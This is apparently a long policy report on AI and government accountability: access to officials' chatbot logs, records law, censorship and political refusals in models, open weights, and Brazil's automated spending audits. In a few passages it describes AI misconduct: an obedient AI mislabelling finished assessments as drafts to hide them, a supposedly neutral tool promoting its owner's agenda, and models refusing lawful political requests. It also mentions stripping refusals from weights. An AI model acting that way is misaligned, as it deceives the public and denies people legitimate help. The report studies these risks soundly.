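| | Fiscal year 2024 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 1,501,432 | 1,707,197 |
| Requests processed | 1,499,265 | 1,635,055 |
| Full-time staff | 5,628 | 4,823 |
| Requests processed per staff member | 266 | 339 |
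| Backlogged requests | 267,056 | 339,671 |
| Backlogged appeals | 5,382 | 11,652 |

The totals don't show who or what wrote the extra requests, so we can't tell from them whether AI caused the increase. The Department of Homeland Security received 60% of all requests and accounted for about half of the increase, and many people ask it for their own immigration files.

Staff cuts probably matter more. At the 2025 pace, the 2024 staff could have processed about 1.9 million requests, enough to shrink the backlog by 200,000. That estimate may be too high, because the smaller 2025 staff may have kept up its pace by choosing easier requests. Agencies closed almost half of all requests in 2025 for procedural or administrative reasons, without deciding what to release.

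AI has made freedom of information requests much cheaper to write than to answer. A chatbot can draft one in seconds for a few cents and adapt it to fifty agencies. Answering a request costs the federal government about $370 on average, based on its total processing costs divided by the number of requests. A legislator's aide with a good drafting tool can create a lot of work for an agency, and so can someone who only wants to obstruct it.

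AI could also make answering requests cheaper. At the 2025 prices Forethought used for its estimates, a model could read 10,000 pages of 600 tokens each for between $2 and several hundred dollars. Redaction also looks suitable for automation, because personal privacy accounted for 61% of the exemptions agencies cited in 2025, and software is good at finding names and addresses. Judging whether releasing a police technique would help criminals is harder to automate, and exemptions for such techniques made up another 23%.

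The software's mistakes limit the savings. If a release of 10,000 pages has two private names on each page and the software misses one name in a thousand, the release exposes 20 people. Agencies will want staff to check the results, which may soon cost more than the rest of the work.

Whoever controls the software can also set it to withhold too much. If officials told an obedient AI system to label finished assessments as drafts, it would do so without objecting.

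## Obtaining records of what officials told their AI

In January 2025 somebody asked Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for the full ChatGPT history of its minister, Peter Kyle. The department refused at first, but released part of it in March after a narrower request. City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts* reports that Kyle had asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts would reach a "wide audience", and what antimatter was.

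A finished policy rarely shows what the official who wrote it wanted to achieve or which objections they had heard. The official's chat logs with an AI may show both. A requester can get a log only if the AI system created it, somebody kept it, the law treats it as a public record, and no exemption lets the government withhold it.

### Was there a log, and did anyone keep it?

Officials' chats with AI can go unrecorded without anyone breaking a rule. The US National Archives, in *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), notes that some AI products let each user choose whether to save prompts and results. A contract that forbids the AI company to retain data can leave a whole agency's chats unrecorded.

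Other logs record too little or are not kept long enough. Someone requested the data in ChatGPT accounts that Scottish ministers had created on government devices. According to the Scottish Government's *Scottish Ministers usage of ChatGPT*, the logs for those devices showed no minister opening ChatGPT in the period requested. But the government keeps these logs for only six months, and they would not show what a minister did on a personal phone.

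US agencies can lawfully destroy many AI records quickly. If an agency needs a record for less than 180 days and has no legal or financial reason to keep it, the agency can destroy it as soon as it is no longer useful. If an official used the record to produce a later one, the agency can destroy the earlier record once the later one exists. A reporter who waits for the final report before requesting the prompts used to write it may find that the agency has already destroyed them.

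### The National Archives memo

The National Archives sent agencies a memo on 21 August 2026 explaining how the Federal Records Act, which governs what agencies must keep, applies to AI. Using an AI system does not by itself create a record. Information is a record only if the agency made or received it in the course of public business and preserved it, or has reason to preserve it, as evidence of what the agency did or because the information is valuable. Agencies are supposed to consider factors such as whether staff relied on the material in a decision, circulated it or put it into an agency system.

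A prompt is likely to be a record if the agency has saved it in its own system and staff have either circulated it or used it for official purposes beyond their personal convenience. Prompts that an employee keeps only as reminders and does not circulate are likely to be personal files, like rough notes. In the memo's example, an employee asks a chatbot some questions for a white paper and leaves the history on in case she needs it. She then changes topic and never uses or shares the answers, so they are probably not records.

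An agency may also keep an audit trail, a log of everything its employees do in an AI system. The log is not a record just because the agency keeps it, but it becomes one if, for example, the security department extracts part of it to investigate an employee for misusing resources. Managers can therefore turn the log into a record by using it to check their staff, but outsiders who want to check the managers cannot.

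Records rules are weakest for chats that exist only on a vendor's platform, such as ChatGPT or Claude. The National Archives says an agency has not necessarily "received" these chats unless someone both captures them in an agency system, for example by downloading them, and uses them officially.

Much of this is sensible, since the government doesn't need to archive every abandoned search. The difficult cases are chats that affected a decision but never left the chatbot. Suppose an official asks ChatGPT which benefit claimants to investigate first, reads the answer and gives the instruction by phone. Her reliance on the answer in a decision is a reason to call it a record. But the memo's list of likely records requires that the answer be saved in an agency system, and she never saved it there. The agency itself has the main responsibility for deciding whether it counts as a record.

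Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) argue in the Just Security article *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI interactions. Marcum (2026) wrote in a social media post that the public did not seem to have had a chance to comment on the policy.

The criticism seems right about vendor-held chats, because agencies could capture them in much the same way as messages on apps such as Signal and WhatsApp. For those apps, the National Archives' *Recordkeeping Requirements for Records Created on Third-Party Messaging Applications* describes automated tools that capture every message so that the agency can sort them afterwards.

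The memo interprets only the Federal Records Act. A judge in a freedom of information case might define a record more broadly, but that won't help a requester if the agency has already deleted the chat.

### The president's chats

A separate law, the Presidential Records Act, covers the White House. TIME reported in October 2026 that President Trump had spent hours talking to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, during a meeting with Musk in December 2025. He reportedly asked how Venezuelans would respond if Nicolás Maduro were captured, and he ordered the capture a few weeks later. In a letter of 28 October, House Judiciary Democrats (2026) told him that any prompts he or his staff had used for official duties, and the chatbots' answers, belonged to the United States and had to be preserved.

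They also asked for a briefing by 11 November on security safeguards and on who else could see the chats, according to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026). The article adds that no evidence shows Grok determined the operation. A log could help settle whether it did. For example, if Trump had asked Grok only after giving the order, Grok could hardly have persuaded him to give it.

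The Act itself is in dispute. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the administration relied on a Justice Department opinion to set its own record-keeping policy, and that experts say this made mandatory preservation rules optional. DRG News (2026) reported that in May a court ordered White House offices and all the president's advisers to comply with the Act in full. By late August the case had reached an appeals court, where former leaders of the National Archives supported the Act, according to American Oversight's *Former US archivists warn that Trump’s effort to ignore records law jeopardizes* (2026).

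In *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*, Cortellessa (2026) described the demand as a preview of the scrutiny Trump would face if Democrats won the House. They won it days later, so from January they will be able to issue subpoenas instead of writing letters.

### Notes, drafts and exemptions

Even when a chat is a public record, officials can often withhold it under exemptions for internal deliberations. These exemptions are meant to let staff argue frankly before a decision without worrying that their half-formed ideas will be published.

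As of September 2026, no court had published a decision on how federal or state records laws apply to officials' chats with AI, according to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026). Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, has sent dozens of requests for records of AI use to more than fifteen federal agencies. The housing department refused to release prompts and responses used in making policy, saying they were part of its deliberations. Colorado Springs gave a similar reason for withholding its mayor's chats from a television station.

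The argument for secrecy is weaker for an official's conversations with a chatbot than for a meeting, because the official is the only participant with a career to protect.

Pennsylvania's governor used this exemption when WITF, a public broadcaster, asked more than two dozen state agencies for their ChatGPT logs. His office called the chats "internal, predecisional deliberations" and also argued they were notes for employees' personal use. The state's independent Office of Open Records largely agreed. Melissa Melewsky, a media lawyer quoted in WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials’ AI conversations may be limited*, says every chat is still "presumptively public" unless the agency proves an exemption applies.

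Kentucky's attorney general reached a similar conclusion in November 2025, after Louisville withheld its employees' ChatGPT logs. *“Preliminary” by Policy?* (Brummett, 2026) explains that the attorney general considered prompts preliminary, like the first notes for a draft, because employees use them to brainstorm. The chatbot's answers also counted as preliminary, because Louisville required a person to review and edit all AI output before it became a finished product. The opinion applies only to cities with a similar policy.

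Pennsylvania also lets employees use generative AI only for drafts that a person then reviews, which could make most of their chats exempt from disclosure. Brummett advises agencies that want to release only final products to require human review and to describe AI use in their policies as drafting help. Human review is a good safeguard, but a rule requiring it doesn't prove that anybody followed it. The chat logs would show whether staff had just pasted in the chatbot's text, but the rule gives the agency a reason to withhold them.

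WITF obtained one log from Pennsylvania's ChatGPT pilot, which involved 175 employees. In it, an employee asked for a summary of a think tank's article on zoning, and the governor's housing plan later used similar language. His administration said the summary "did not meaningfully influence" the plan. That may be true, since housing advocates often propose the same reforms, but nobody outside the government can tell from a single log.

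Online Journalism Awards' *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* describes how a reporter in Washington State obtained thousands of pages of local officials' chats with ChatGPT. Bellingham's mayor sent the state a letter asking it to fund a Native American tribe, and about half of the letter came verbatim from ChatGPT. Other chats led to an allegation of bid-rigging. Many AI-generated documents lacked the label that state guidelines require.

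Brummett notes that Washington's law also exempts deliberation, although WPSU describes the law as more open than Pennsylvania's. The difference probably depends partly on how often officials choose to use the exemption.

### Britain's rule and its cost limit

*Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from Britain's freedom of information regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out a much simpler rule. If staff use AI for work, the law covers both their prompts and the AI's output. If the tool keeps past conversations, the authority must search the tool when a request covers them. The authority should also move official material into its own records system. The ICO announced the guidance on 6 May 2026, more than a year after Kyle's chats became public.

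The British and American approaches differ most over chats that an official leaves on ChatGPT. Under the American memo, leaving them there may stop them from becoming records, but British officials still have to search for them. An authority also can't withhold an AI's answer merely because it was wrong.

The main obstacle in Britain is cost. A central government department can refuse a request that would cost more than £600, or 24 hours of work. A ChatGPT export contains a readable web page of the chats, a data file with details about each interaction, and any attachments. In *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025), DSIT said that converting the data file into readable form and then separating Kyle's official use from his private use would exceed the limit.

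But DSIT told the requester that a plain text copy of Peter Kyle's official chats would be affordable. It released *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) within a month of the narrower request.

Broader requests have failed. The UK government refused one request to a department for every minister's chats, with the dates, times and related policy documents, because of the cost. It refused another as "vexatious", a legal term that can cover a sincere request if answering it would be too burdensome. When someone asked for official chats by any of DSIT's ministers, DSIT referred them to Kyle's and said the others had not used ChatGPT in an official capacity.

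### What the logs show

*GovChat* presents the first collection of chatbot logs from American governments, which researchers gathered through public records requests. The collection contains 3,216 chat threads from 15 state and local jurisdictions in Texas, California, Washington, Georgia and Minnesota, covering 2023 to 2026. Officials used chatbots for policy analysis in 651 threads (20%), contracting in 508 (16%) and public outreach in 319 (10%), as well as for ordinary office work such as drafting emails.

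Nineteen percent of the legal citations that the chatbots generated were wrong. If errors were independent, a memo with five of these citations would have about a 65% chance of containing at least one error. Errors probably cluster, so the real figure may be lower. Some officials may also have caught the errors before using the text. The researchers also found misstatements of the law and cases where officials left value judgments to the chatbot.

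These numbers cover only governments that released their logs, and those governments may differ from the rest. In autumn 2026, Steven Hsieh, a reporter for the AI news site Transformer, found that few governments release them. He sent more than 150 requests to over 120 local governments, asking for chats that officials had used in writing laws. His article, *Rewrite this as a new ordinance*, reports that some refused, citing legal privileges, and a handful sent screenshots of a few chats. Many were still searching when he published.

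Only Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia (population about 20,000), sent his complete history. It contained 1,974 sessions from a free ChatGPT account between November 2023 and September 2026, nearly two a day.

In December 2025 Spell gave ChatGPT another county's proposed rules for data centres and asked it to rewrite them for Kingsland, which it did in under a minute. ChatGPT wrote and edited most of the final document, including the standards for noise and water, and the city council passed it 3–0 less than three months later. One council member praised the work and said he didn't know who had put it together.

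The council could still read the ordinance and vote against it, so the chat log mainly showed who had written it. Closer to the evidence an overseer needs is a different session, in which Spell asked for help to "reword this [email] without sound like we broke the law". This doesn't prove that the city broke the law, but a reporter could not have learned from the finished email that he was worried about it.

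Kingsland may be unusual. An official with something serious to hide would be less likely to hand over everything. Spell also does work that a bigger city would give to a lawyer or a grant writer, so he may rely on ChatGPT more than most city managers do.

### Chats inside companies

A reporter can't normally use a freedom of information law to get a chief executive's prompts. Somebody has to sue the company or persuade prosecutors to investigate. In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, US authorities treat AI prompts much like search-engine queries and have used people's prompts against them in cases including fraud and arson.

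Legal privilege can block access to these records. In general, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and the work-product rule protects material that a lawyer or client prepares for a lawsuit. Whether either covers a prompt depends on who wrote it, why, and whether a lawyer was involved. A chief executive who asks a chatbot, without involving a lawyer, how to make a failed safety test sound better to investors probably has no privilege. The claim is much stronger if the company's lawyer asks about the same test while preparing to defend a lawsuit.

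Using an outside company's chatbot doesn't necessarily waive work-product protection. The Mondaq commentary describes a court ruling that people waive it only when they disclose material to an adversary, or in a way likely to let an adversary obtain it.

This gives companies a reason to route awkward questions through their lawyers. A judge can still ask what the prompts were really for, but only after somebody has learned enough to bring a case. Company directors don't need to sue, so they may be able to find out much sooner.

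### Logging, flagging and access to secrets

Governments could require logs of officials' AI use instead of leaving logging to each user's settings. Officials would do public business only through accounts that save every prompt and answer, along with the time and model name, and they could not turn off logging or delete anything. The court order on presidential records is a precedent, since it forbids White House staff to send official text messages without copying them to an official account.

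The most obvious drawback of keeping these records is the risk to privacy. A caseworker's prompts may include a claimant's medical history, and a complete log keeps it for years. The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025) tells personnel to minimise data collection and to design prompts that don't generate or disclose sensitive information. This would make any log safer to store, but some work, such as deciding a disability claim, requires sensitive details.

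A log of everything a defence ministry has asked its AI would also be valuable to foreign spies. But if the log isn't kept on a government system, it is often kept on a vendor's. The House Democrats complained that Trump had discussed a military operation with a chatbot owned by a man with large business interests in China. Mandatory logging on secure systems might have been safer.

The effect on candour is harder to predict. Worthy's research on British freedom of information law suggests that ordinary civil servants would adapt, but senior politicians might move their conversations to private phones. One compromise is to keep every record but limit who can read it, for example by giving an independent auditor immediate access and applying the usual exemptions to requests from everyone else.

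With automatic flagging, software would read the logs and alert an overseer to suspicious requests, such as a minister asking for a list of officials likely to refuse illegal orders. The overseer wouldn't need to know in advance what to ask for, which is a big advantage over freedom of information requests.

It would also produce many false alarms. If 100,000 employees each have ten chats a day and the software wrongly flags one chat in a thousand, the overseer gets 1,000 false alarms a day. Flagging also discourages candour more than logging does, because an official might trigger an investigation by asking whether a plan is legal. Limiting flags to a short list of serious triggers would reduce both problems. The alerts would have to go to somebody the minister can't dismiss, such as a legislative auditor. Otherwise, the minister could use the system to find disloyal staff.

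Classified work needs a different arrangement, since freedom of information laws exempt it. The Democrats' letter cites two examples from news reports to show what is at stake. In one, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report whose author had relied on a chatbot that misidentified the cargo. In the other, a strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed at least 123 children was reportedly due in part to "overreliance" on AI.

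Legislators and inspectors with security clearance could read logs of such uses on secure premises and publish only a summary, for example of how often AI contributed to choosing targets. Every additional reader raises the risk of a leak, so the group would have to be small. Its members also couldn't tell the public exactly what they had found, which would make it easier for a government to ignore them.

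Logging seems the best place to start, because flagging software and cleared inspectors both need logs to review. A log also has some value even if nobody opens it until a court case five years later.

### A worked request

A vague request is easy to refuse or misunderstand. Choi (2026) describes a request to a Californian city for "generative AI records", which could mean anything from a single prompt to a software contract. A much more precise request, to the Australian Department of Health, was for one named official's chat logs and other records of AI use between 1 February and 23 April 2026.

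Suppose a reporter thinks that officials at an imaginary US Department of Benefits used AI to write a new rule on fraud checks. She could send this:

> Under the Freedom of Information Act, I request these records from 1 September to 31 October 2026 about the proposed rule on fraud checks: (1) all prompts that Deputy Secretary Jane Roe and her chief of staff, John Doe, entered into ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot or the department's own chatbot, and the answers they received, including official business on personal accounts; (2) the date, time, account and model name for each chat, and the names of any files they uploaded; and (3) records showing whether these accounts saved chat history, when anybody changed that setting or deleted chats, and how long the department's rules required it to keep the chats. Please search the AI services as well as the department's own files. For item 1, plain text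 or a readable web-page export is fine. If item 2 would delay item 1, please send item 1 first. If you withhold any part, please identify the exemption and release the rest.

The rule's subject and the two names keep the search small, and asking for readable text avoids the problem that made the first request for Kyle's chats fail. In Britain she might leave out item 2 at first, because the data file pushed that request over the cost limit.

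The department may reply that chats on ChatGPT's servers aren't federal records. She would then have to argue that Roe relied on them in a decision. Signs of this in the published rule, such as a citation to a nonexistent court case, would help her. She should send the request as soon as she hears about the rule, since the department may be free to delete the prompts once the final text exists.

Item 3 could be useful even if the department refuses everything else. If the records show that Roe turned off her chat history on the day she started work on the rule, the reporter can ask her why.

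## Keeping independent AI available to citizens and overseers

Suppose the Department of Benefits eventually sends the reporter 8,000 pages of chats. An AI tool could read them for her. But if she uses the department's own chatbot, officials may be able to see which names she searches for, and they can close her account before she finishes.

An AI tool used to investigate someone is independent if that person has no control over it. Whoever trains a model can teach it to avoid certain subjects. The company or agency that hosts it can add filters or cut users off, and an internet provider or a government can also cut them off. Anyone who can read the queries learns what the investigator suspects, which may give an official time to prepare an excuse. Independence also depends on who is being investigated, so a foreign company's chatbot may be a good choice for investigating a minister but a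 bad one for investigating that company.

### How governments restrict access

The simplest way to keep independent AI from citizens is to block foreign services. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu) reports that China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023. Russia may now be doing the same. In September 2026, users in 27 Russian regions complained that they couldn't reach ChatGPT. The technology site Comss tried five connection points in Russia, and each time the connection to the main site broke off before it reached OpenAI's servers, according to The Moscow Times' *В России могли начать блокировку ChatGPT* (2026). That looks like a state block, although some other OpenAI addresses still worked.

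AI companies also shut Russians out. In mid-November Anthropic barred employees of Russian-registered companies from using Claude, even while abroad. Charter 97's *Nearly 90% Of Russians Have No Access To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites an estimate by a Russian AI company, which may not be neutral, that up to 90% of Claude's Russian users may have run into restrictions. Resellers fill part of the gap. Their number grew from almost none at the end of 2025 to about 50 by August 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *Россияне начали тратить сотни миллионов на «подпольный» доступ к ИИ после блокировок* (2026). But using a reseller adds another party who may be able to read the queries.

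A government can also cut off internet access entirely. Iran kept most of its population offline for about 88 days in 2026, according to *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), written for the democracy group Freedom House. In May, Iranian providers began selling "Internet Pro", which reached the global internet at five times the normal price and required subscribers to consent to surveillance. Vesteinsson found that internet freedom fell in 16 of the 38 countries assessed and rose in eight, with a global decline for the sixteenth year running. Virtual private networks (VPNs) can get around many blocks, but TechRadar's *From age verification to weakening encryption* reports that Freedom House found 21 of 72 countries had tried to block them or similar tools.

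Licensing lets a government keep AI available while controlling its answers. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The regulator also audits how models answer sensitive questions.

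Russia is taking a similar approach. *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) describes a law in force since September that offers state support to developers of "sovereign" and "national" models. A model qualifies only if its developer is a Russian company, Russian-owned data centres in Russia generate and store its answers, and it passes a test of "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The government hasn't yet adopted the rules for the test. A Russian journalist who relied on such a model would depend on the state's goodwill for the model's training and hosting and for the secrecy of her queries.

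Courts can act against particular answers. After Grok posted vulgar insults about Turkey's President Erdoğan on X in July 2025, an Ankara court blocked some of the chatbot's content, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). The order seems to have been narrower than the ban on Grok described in AP's *Turkish court orders ban on Elon Musk’s AI chatbot Grok* (2025). Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) reports that the authorities had identified about 50 posts. Nazli's *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account* (2025) reports that a second order, in September, covered Grok's whole X account but had not yet been enforced.

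Turkey had a plausible complaint about the insults, but a court could use the same power against an accurate answer about a president's finances.

Governments can also pressure the company. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy about AI companies that train models to "surreptitiously" produce "ideologically motivated distortions". Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the premise speculative. A rule against hidden bias could help an auditor, who needs accurate answers. But the president appoints the commissioners, and a company that fears an investigation may train its model to soften its criticism of him. An executive order already requires the government's own AI systems to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Forethought supports these requirements and would like to see them in statute.

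### How models answer political questions

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, in 100 separate conversations each. When they asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the time, and the American models less than 3%.

A user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing, but the Chinese models also gave completely inaccurate answers to 8% to 22% of the questions, compared with 6% to 10% for the others. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

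The study can't prove that regulation caused the difference, but some of its findings suggest it did. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive questions, and the Chinese model that refused least was a version from before the 2023 measures took effect.

A later experiment used more recent models and a better comparison. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, then changed only the city names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China and 24.0% of the same requests set in a foreign democracy. Kimi, for example, planned a petition for a Canadian city but refused to plan one for Chinese cities.

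The models refused 60% of requests to organise people and 33% of requests to express an opinion, and they often refused even when the campaign supported the government. This matters for the accountability chain because citizens who find a wrong usually have to organise before anybody acts on it. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models more often deflected requests, for instance by sending the user to official channels, so counting only outright refusals would miss some of the control.

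Foreign models have this problem too. The American models in the same experiment refused 22.9% of the requests about China and none of those about a foreign democracy. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten commercial models from an Australian internet address, asking for flyers and poems that criticised various governments. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14% of those about freer countries. The Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about online speech, couldn't determine the cause. It wants AI companies to publish the government requests that affect their models' answers.

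Training data may be part of the explanation. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes research in *Nature* in which models were asked the same political questions in Chinese and in English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus, compared with the roughly 50% expected if language made no difference. This could happen without anyone pressing OpenAI or Anthropic, because the Chinese text that models learn from includes state media. An overseer can partly guard against it by asking each question in two languages.

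A company that hosts a model can restrict it without changing its training. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) found that Moonshot, which hosts the model Kimi K3, used a filter outside the model to block 55 of 200 prompts containing claims critical of China. Someone running a copy on another server would avoid the filter, but not any refusals that Moonshot had trained into the model.

### Access without demand

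Even an independent tool achieves little if people don't use it to look for political information. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this between 2015 and 2017 with about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities. They set aside 331 who already had tools for getting around censorship and divided the others at random:

| | No access tool | Free access for 18 months |
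|---|---|---|
| No encouragement | 185 students | 313 students |
| Encouragement to read foreign news | 328 students | 650 students |

The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, students received newsletters about blocked foreign news sites. For the next two, they could earn $2.50 for each of four quizzes by finding the answer on the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*.

Only 55% of the students who received free access and nothing else activated it. About a quarter of those then barely used it, and fewer than 5% of the active users regularly read foreign news, which is at most one in fifty of everyone with free access. By contrast, 86% of students who won a subscription to a Chinese video service activated it within a week, so a lack of interest in free things wasn't the reason.

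The quizzes changed what students read, but the newsletters made little difference. Encouraged students who had activated the tool increased their reading of the *New York Times* to 5.6 minutes a week, and much of the increase lasted after the payments stopped. When the free access ended, 23% of the encouraged group paid to renew. The access was worth $450 per student at list price, but almost nobody read the news without the quizzes, which cost at most $10.

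Students who did read foreign news ended up with 21.3% less trust in the Chinese government than unexposed students, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from Stanford's SCCEI. But they were no more likely to plan to protest, and the news spread slowly. If a student knew about a sensitive event from foreign news, her roommate was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it.

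Yang told the American Economic Association that "we need to tell people where to look". This suggests that citizens who are given an AI tool should also be given a first task, such as checking what their council spent on road repairs. Journalists and auditors already want the information, so access alone should help them much more than it helps other citizens.

The result may not carry over fully to chatbots. A student in 2016 had to form the habit of visiting a new website, whereas people who already use a chatbot for homework can ask it about a protest in seconds. But they still have to think to ask, and the answer depends heavily on who trained the model.

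### The gap at the frontier

A citizen with an uncensored model may still have a worse one than the government has. Parts of the US government already get frontier models up to 30 days early, and the models' developers can use them even earlier.

Forethought expects computing power to widen the gap. Two years ago, the main obstacle to good epistemic tools was weak models. Models are now mostly good enough, and the main obstacle is that few people have worked seriously on building the tools. As AI takes over that work, anyone with a large computing budget will be able to buy the design, engineering and experiments. A ministry or an AI company could then have an excellent investigative tool within weeks, while a newspaper would still be waiting for a grant to build its own.

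The richest builder could also win the public's trust first. Its tool might seem neutral while serving its owner's agenda, recommending itself and disparaging its rivals. Forethought calls this "trust lock-in" and suggests making tools open enough for outsiders to audit. It also suggests that organisations with less money but better incentives test the tools that richer ones build. Testing costs less than building, and a bad result would give the builder a reason to improve.

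How much the gap matters depends on the job. An older model can find that four winning bidders share an address, and a 30-day delay hardly matters to an audit of last year's contracts. The gap matters much more in an emergency, or if a minister uses the newer model to arrange contracts so that the older one finds nothing.

### Open weights, public computing and guaranteed access

Citizens and overseers could use open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that training produced so that anyone can run a copy. The state could pay for a public computing centre that journalists, researchers and legislators can use. The law could also guarantee overseers access to the same frontier models the government uses.

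| Arrangement | Who could cut it off? | Who could read the queries? |
|---|---|---|
| Company's chatbot | The company, or a government that blocks it | The company |
| Open-weight model on the overseer's computer | Nobody remotely | Nobody else, if the computer is secure |
| Open-weight model at a public computing centre | The centre or its funder | The centre |
| Guaranteed access to a frontier model | The host, if it is willing to break the law | The host, unless the system prevents it |

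Open-weight models give an investigator the most independence. A copy on her own laptop would have kept working through Iran's shutdown, at least for searching files she had already saved. The model's origin still matters, because every copy keeps the refusals built into its weights. Kuteynikov and Popovets report that several Russian companies built their models on Qwen, from China's Alibaba. Those models could have inherited Chinese restrictions before the companies added Russian ones. Users can sometimes remove such restrictions. *Refusal Steering* (2025) shows a modified Qwen model answering political questions that the original refused.

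Public computing mainly helps with cost. Many newsrooms can already afford to have a model read thousands of pages, but developing and testing a new investigative tool could cost far more. A public computing centre would need a budget and managers that the government can't easily remove, or a minister could close it after an embarrassing story.

Guaranteed access is the only one of these remedies that would give overseers the same frontier models as the agencies they check. Whenever an agency received a model, the legislature's auditors and the courts would receive it on the same day, through accounts that the agency could neither read nor close. If a model was too dangerous to release, a few cleared auditors could use it on secure premises. This arrangement would leave out most journalists and citizens, though, and somebody would have to decide who counts as an overseer. If the government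 decides, it could limit access to people it likes.

Wide release carries risks that the other remedies mostly avoid. Nobody can recall published weights, and people who can remove political refusals may also be able to remove safeguards against helping with cyberattacks or weapons. Principals can use the model too. The Moscow Times reports that in February 2026 OpenAI closed accounts linked to Rybar, a project connected to the Russian military, which had used ChatGPT to write posts in three languages. OpenAI could do this because it hosted the model and could see how people used it. If Rybar had run an open-weight model on its own servers, OpenAI couldn't have stopped it.

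Control over a model can threaten a journalist's independence, but it can also stop a propagandist. A reasonable compromise is to publish the weights of models that are good enough for searching records but add little to what an attacker can already do, and to guarantee overseers access to the strongest models. Developers would have to test each model for dangerous abilities before publishing it, because they couldn't correct a mistake afterwards.

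## Auditing public spending by machine in Brazil

In 2016, volunteers in Brazil built Rosie, an independent program that checked the expense claims of members of Congress and posted suspicious ones on Twitter. Government auditors had started work on their own program, Alice, in 2014. It reads tenders, the documents in which public bodies invite companies to bid for contracts.

Brazil was unusually well prepared for both. The Office of the Comptroller General (CGU), which audits the federal executive from the inside, opened a website of spending data in 2004. Congress publishes its members' receipts. The Federal Court of Accounts (TCU) audits the government on behalf of Congress. Many Brazilians also audit public spending unpaid. In *From concerned citizens to civic bots*, the political scientist Fernanda Odilla describes two decades of citizen audits, "social observatories" and training in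 how to use open data.

Federal bodies also reply quickly to freedom of information requests. They received more than 130,000 in 2025 and took 13.9 days on average to reply, according to CGU's *Relatório de Gestão* (2026), though a reply can be a refusal.

### The audit lottery

Brazil has about 5,570 municipalities, which spend federal money on schools, clinics and roads. The comptroller can't inspect them all, so in 2003 it began choosing them by lot. Officials held the draws in public in Brasília, using the national lottery's equipment, and invited journalists and political parties to watch. They drew 26 municipalities at a time at first, then 50 and later 60. State capitals and other very large cities were not eligible, and the odds differed between states.

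For each municipality drawn, the comptroller listed the federal money it had received in recent years and picked projects to inspect, such as a new school or a purchase of medicine. A team of ten or more auditors then spent a week or two there. They went through the accounts, checked that buildings existed and talked to residents. The comptroller published their report online and sent it to the audit court, prosecutors and the municipal council.

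Each draw selected 60 municipalities, so a typical municipality had about a 1% chance of being chosen. If there were three draws a year, a mayor had about a 12% chance of an audit during a four-year term.

The lottery made it hard for anyone to send auditors after opponents or keep them away from friends. It also let researchers compare municipalities that were drawn with similar ones that weren't, a natural experiment that later studies used to measure how published audits affect elections and future corruption. Since 2015 the comptroller has also picked some municipalities by risk, which should uncover more wrongdoing per visit but makes comparisons harder.

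### Rosie and the deputies' receipts

Members of the lower house, called deputies, can claim back work expenses such as flights, fuel, car hire and meals. In 2021, when a dollar was worth about five reais, the limit was between R$30,788 and R$45,612 a month, depending on the deputy's state. The house publishes the claims and receipts. The tax authorities publish the owners, address and main business of each company that issued a receipt, and whether it is still operating.

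Odilla and Veloso (2024), in *Citizens and Their Bots That Sniff Corruption*, trace Rosie's history through interviews, documents and the volunteers' online discussions. Three friends with IT skills asked the public for R$61,280, about $17,000 at the time, and raised 30% more from 1,286 people. The money paid a team of eight for three months. They named the project Operação Serenata de Amor after a Brazilian chocolate, partly because a Swedish politician had lost her position after buying personal items, including a Toblerone, on an official card.

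For each new claim, Rosie looked up the company that had issued the receipt and ran a series of tests. These included checks for unusually expensive meals, companies with inactive registrations, and deputies who had apparently spent money on the same day in places too far apart to visit. The results went to Jarbas, a public dashboard where anyone could look up the details of a claim. The project later expanded to the Senate, according to Serenata de Amor's documentation.

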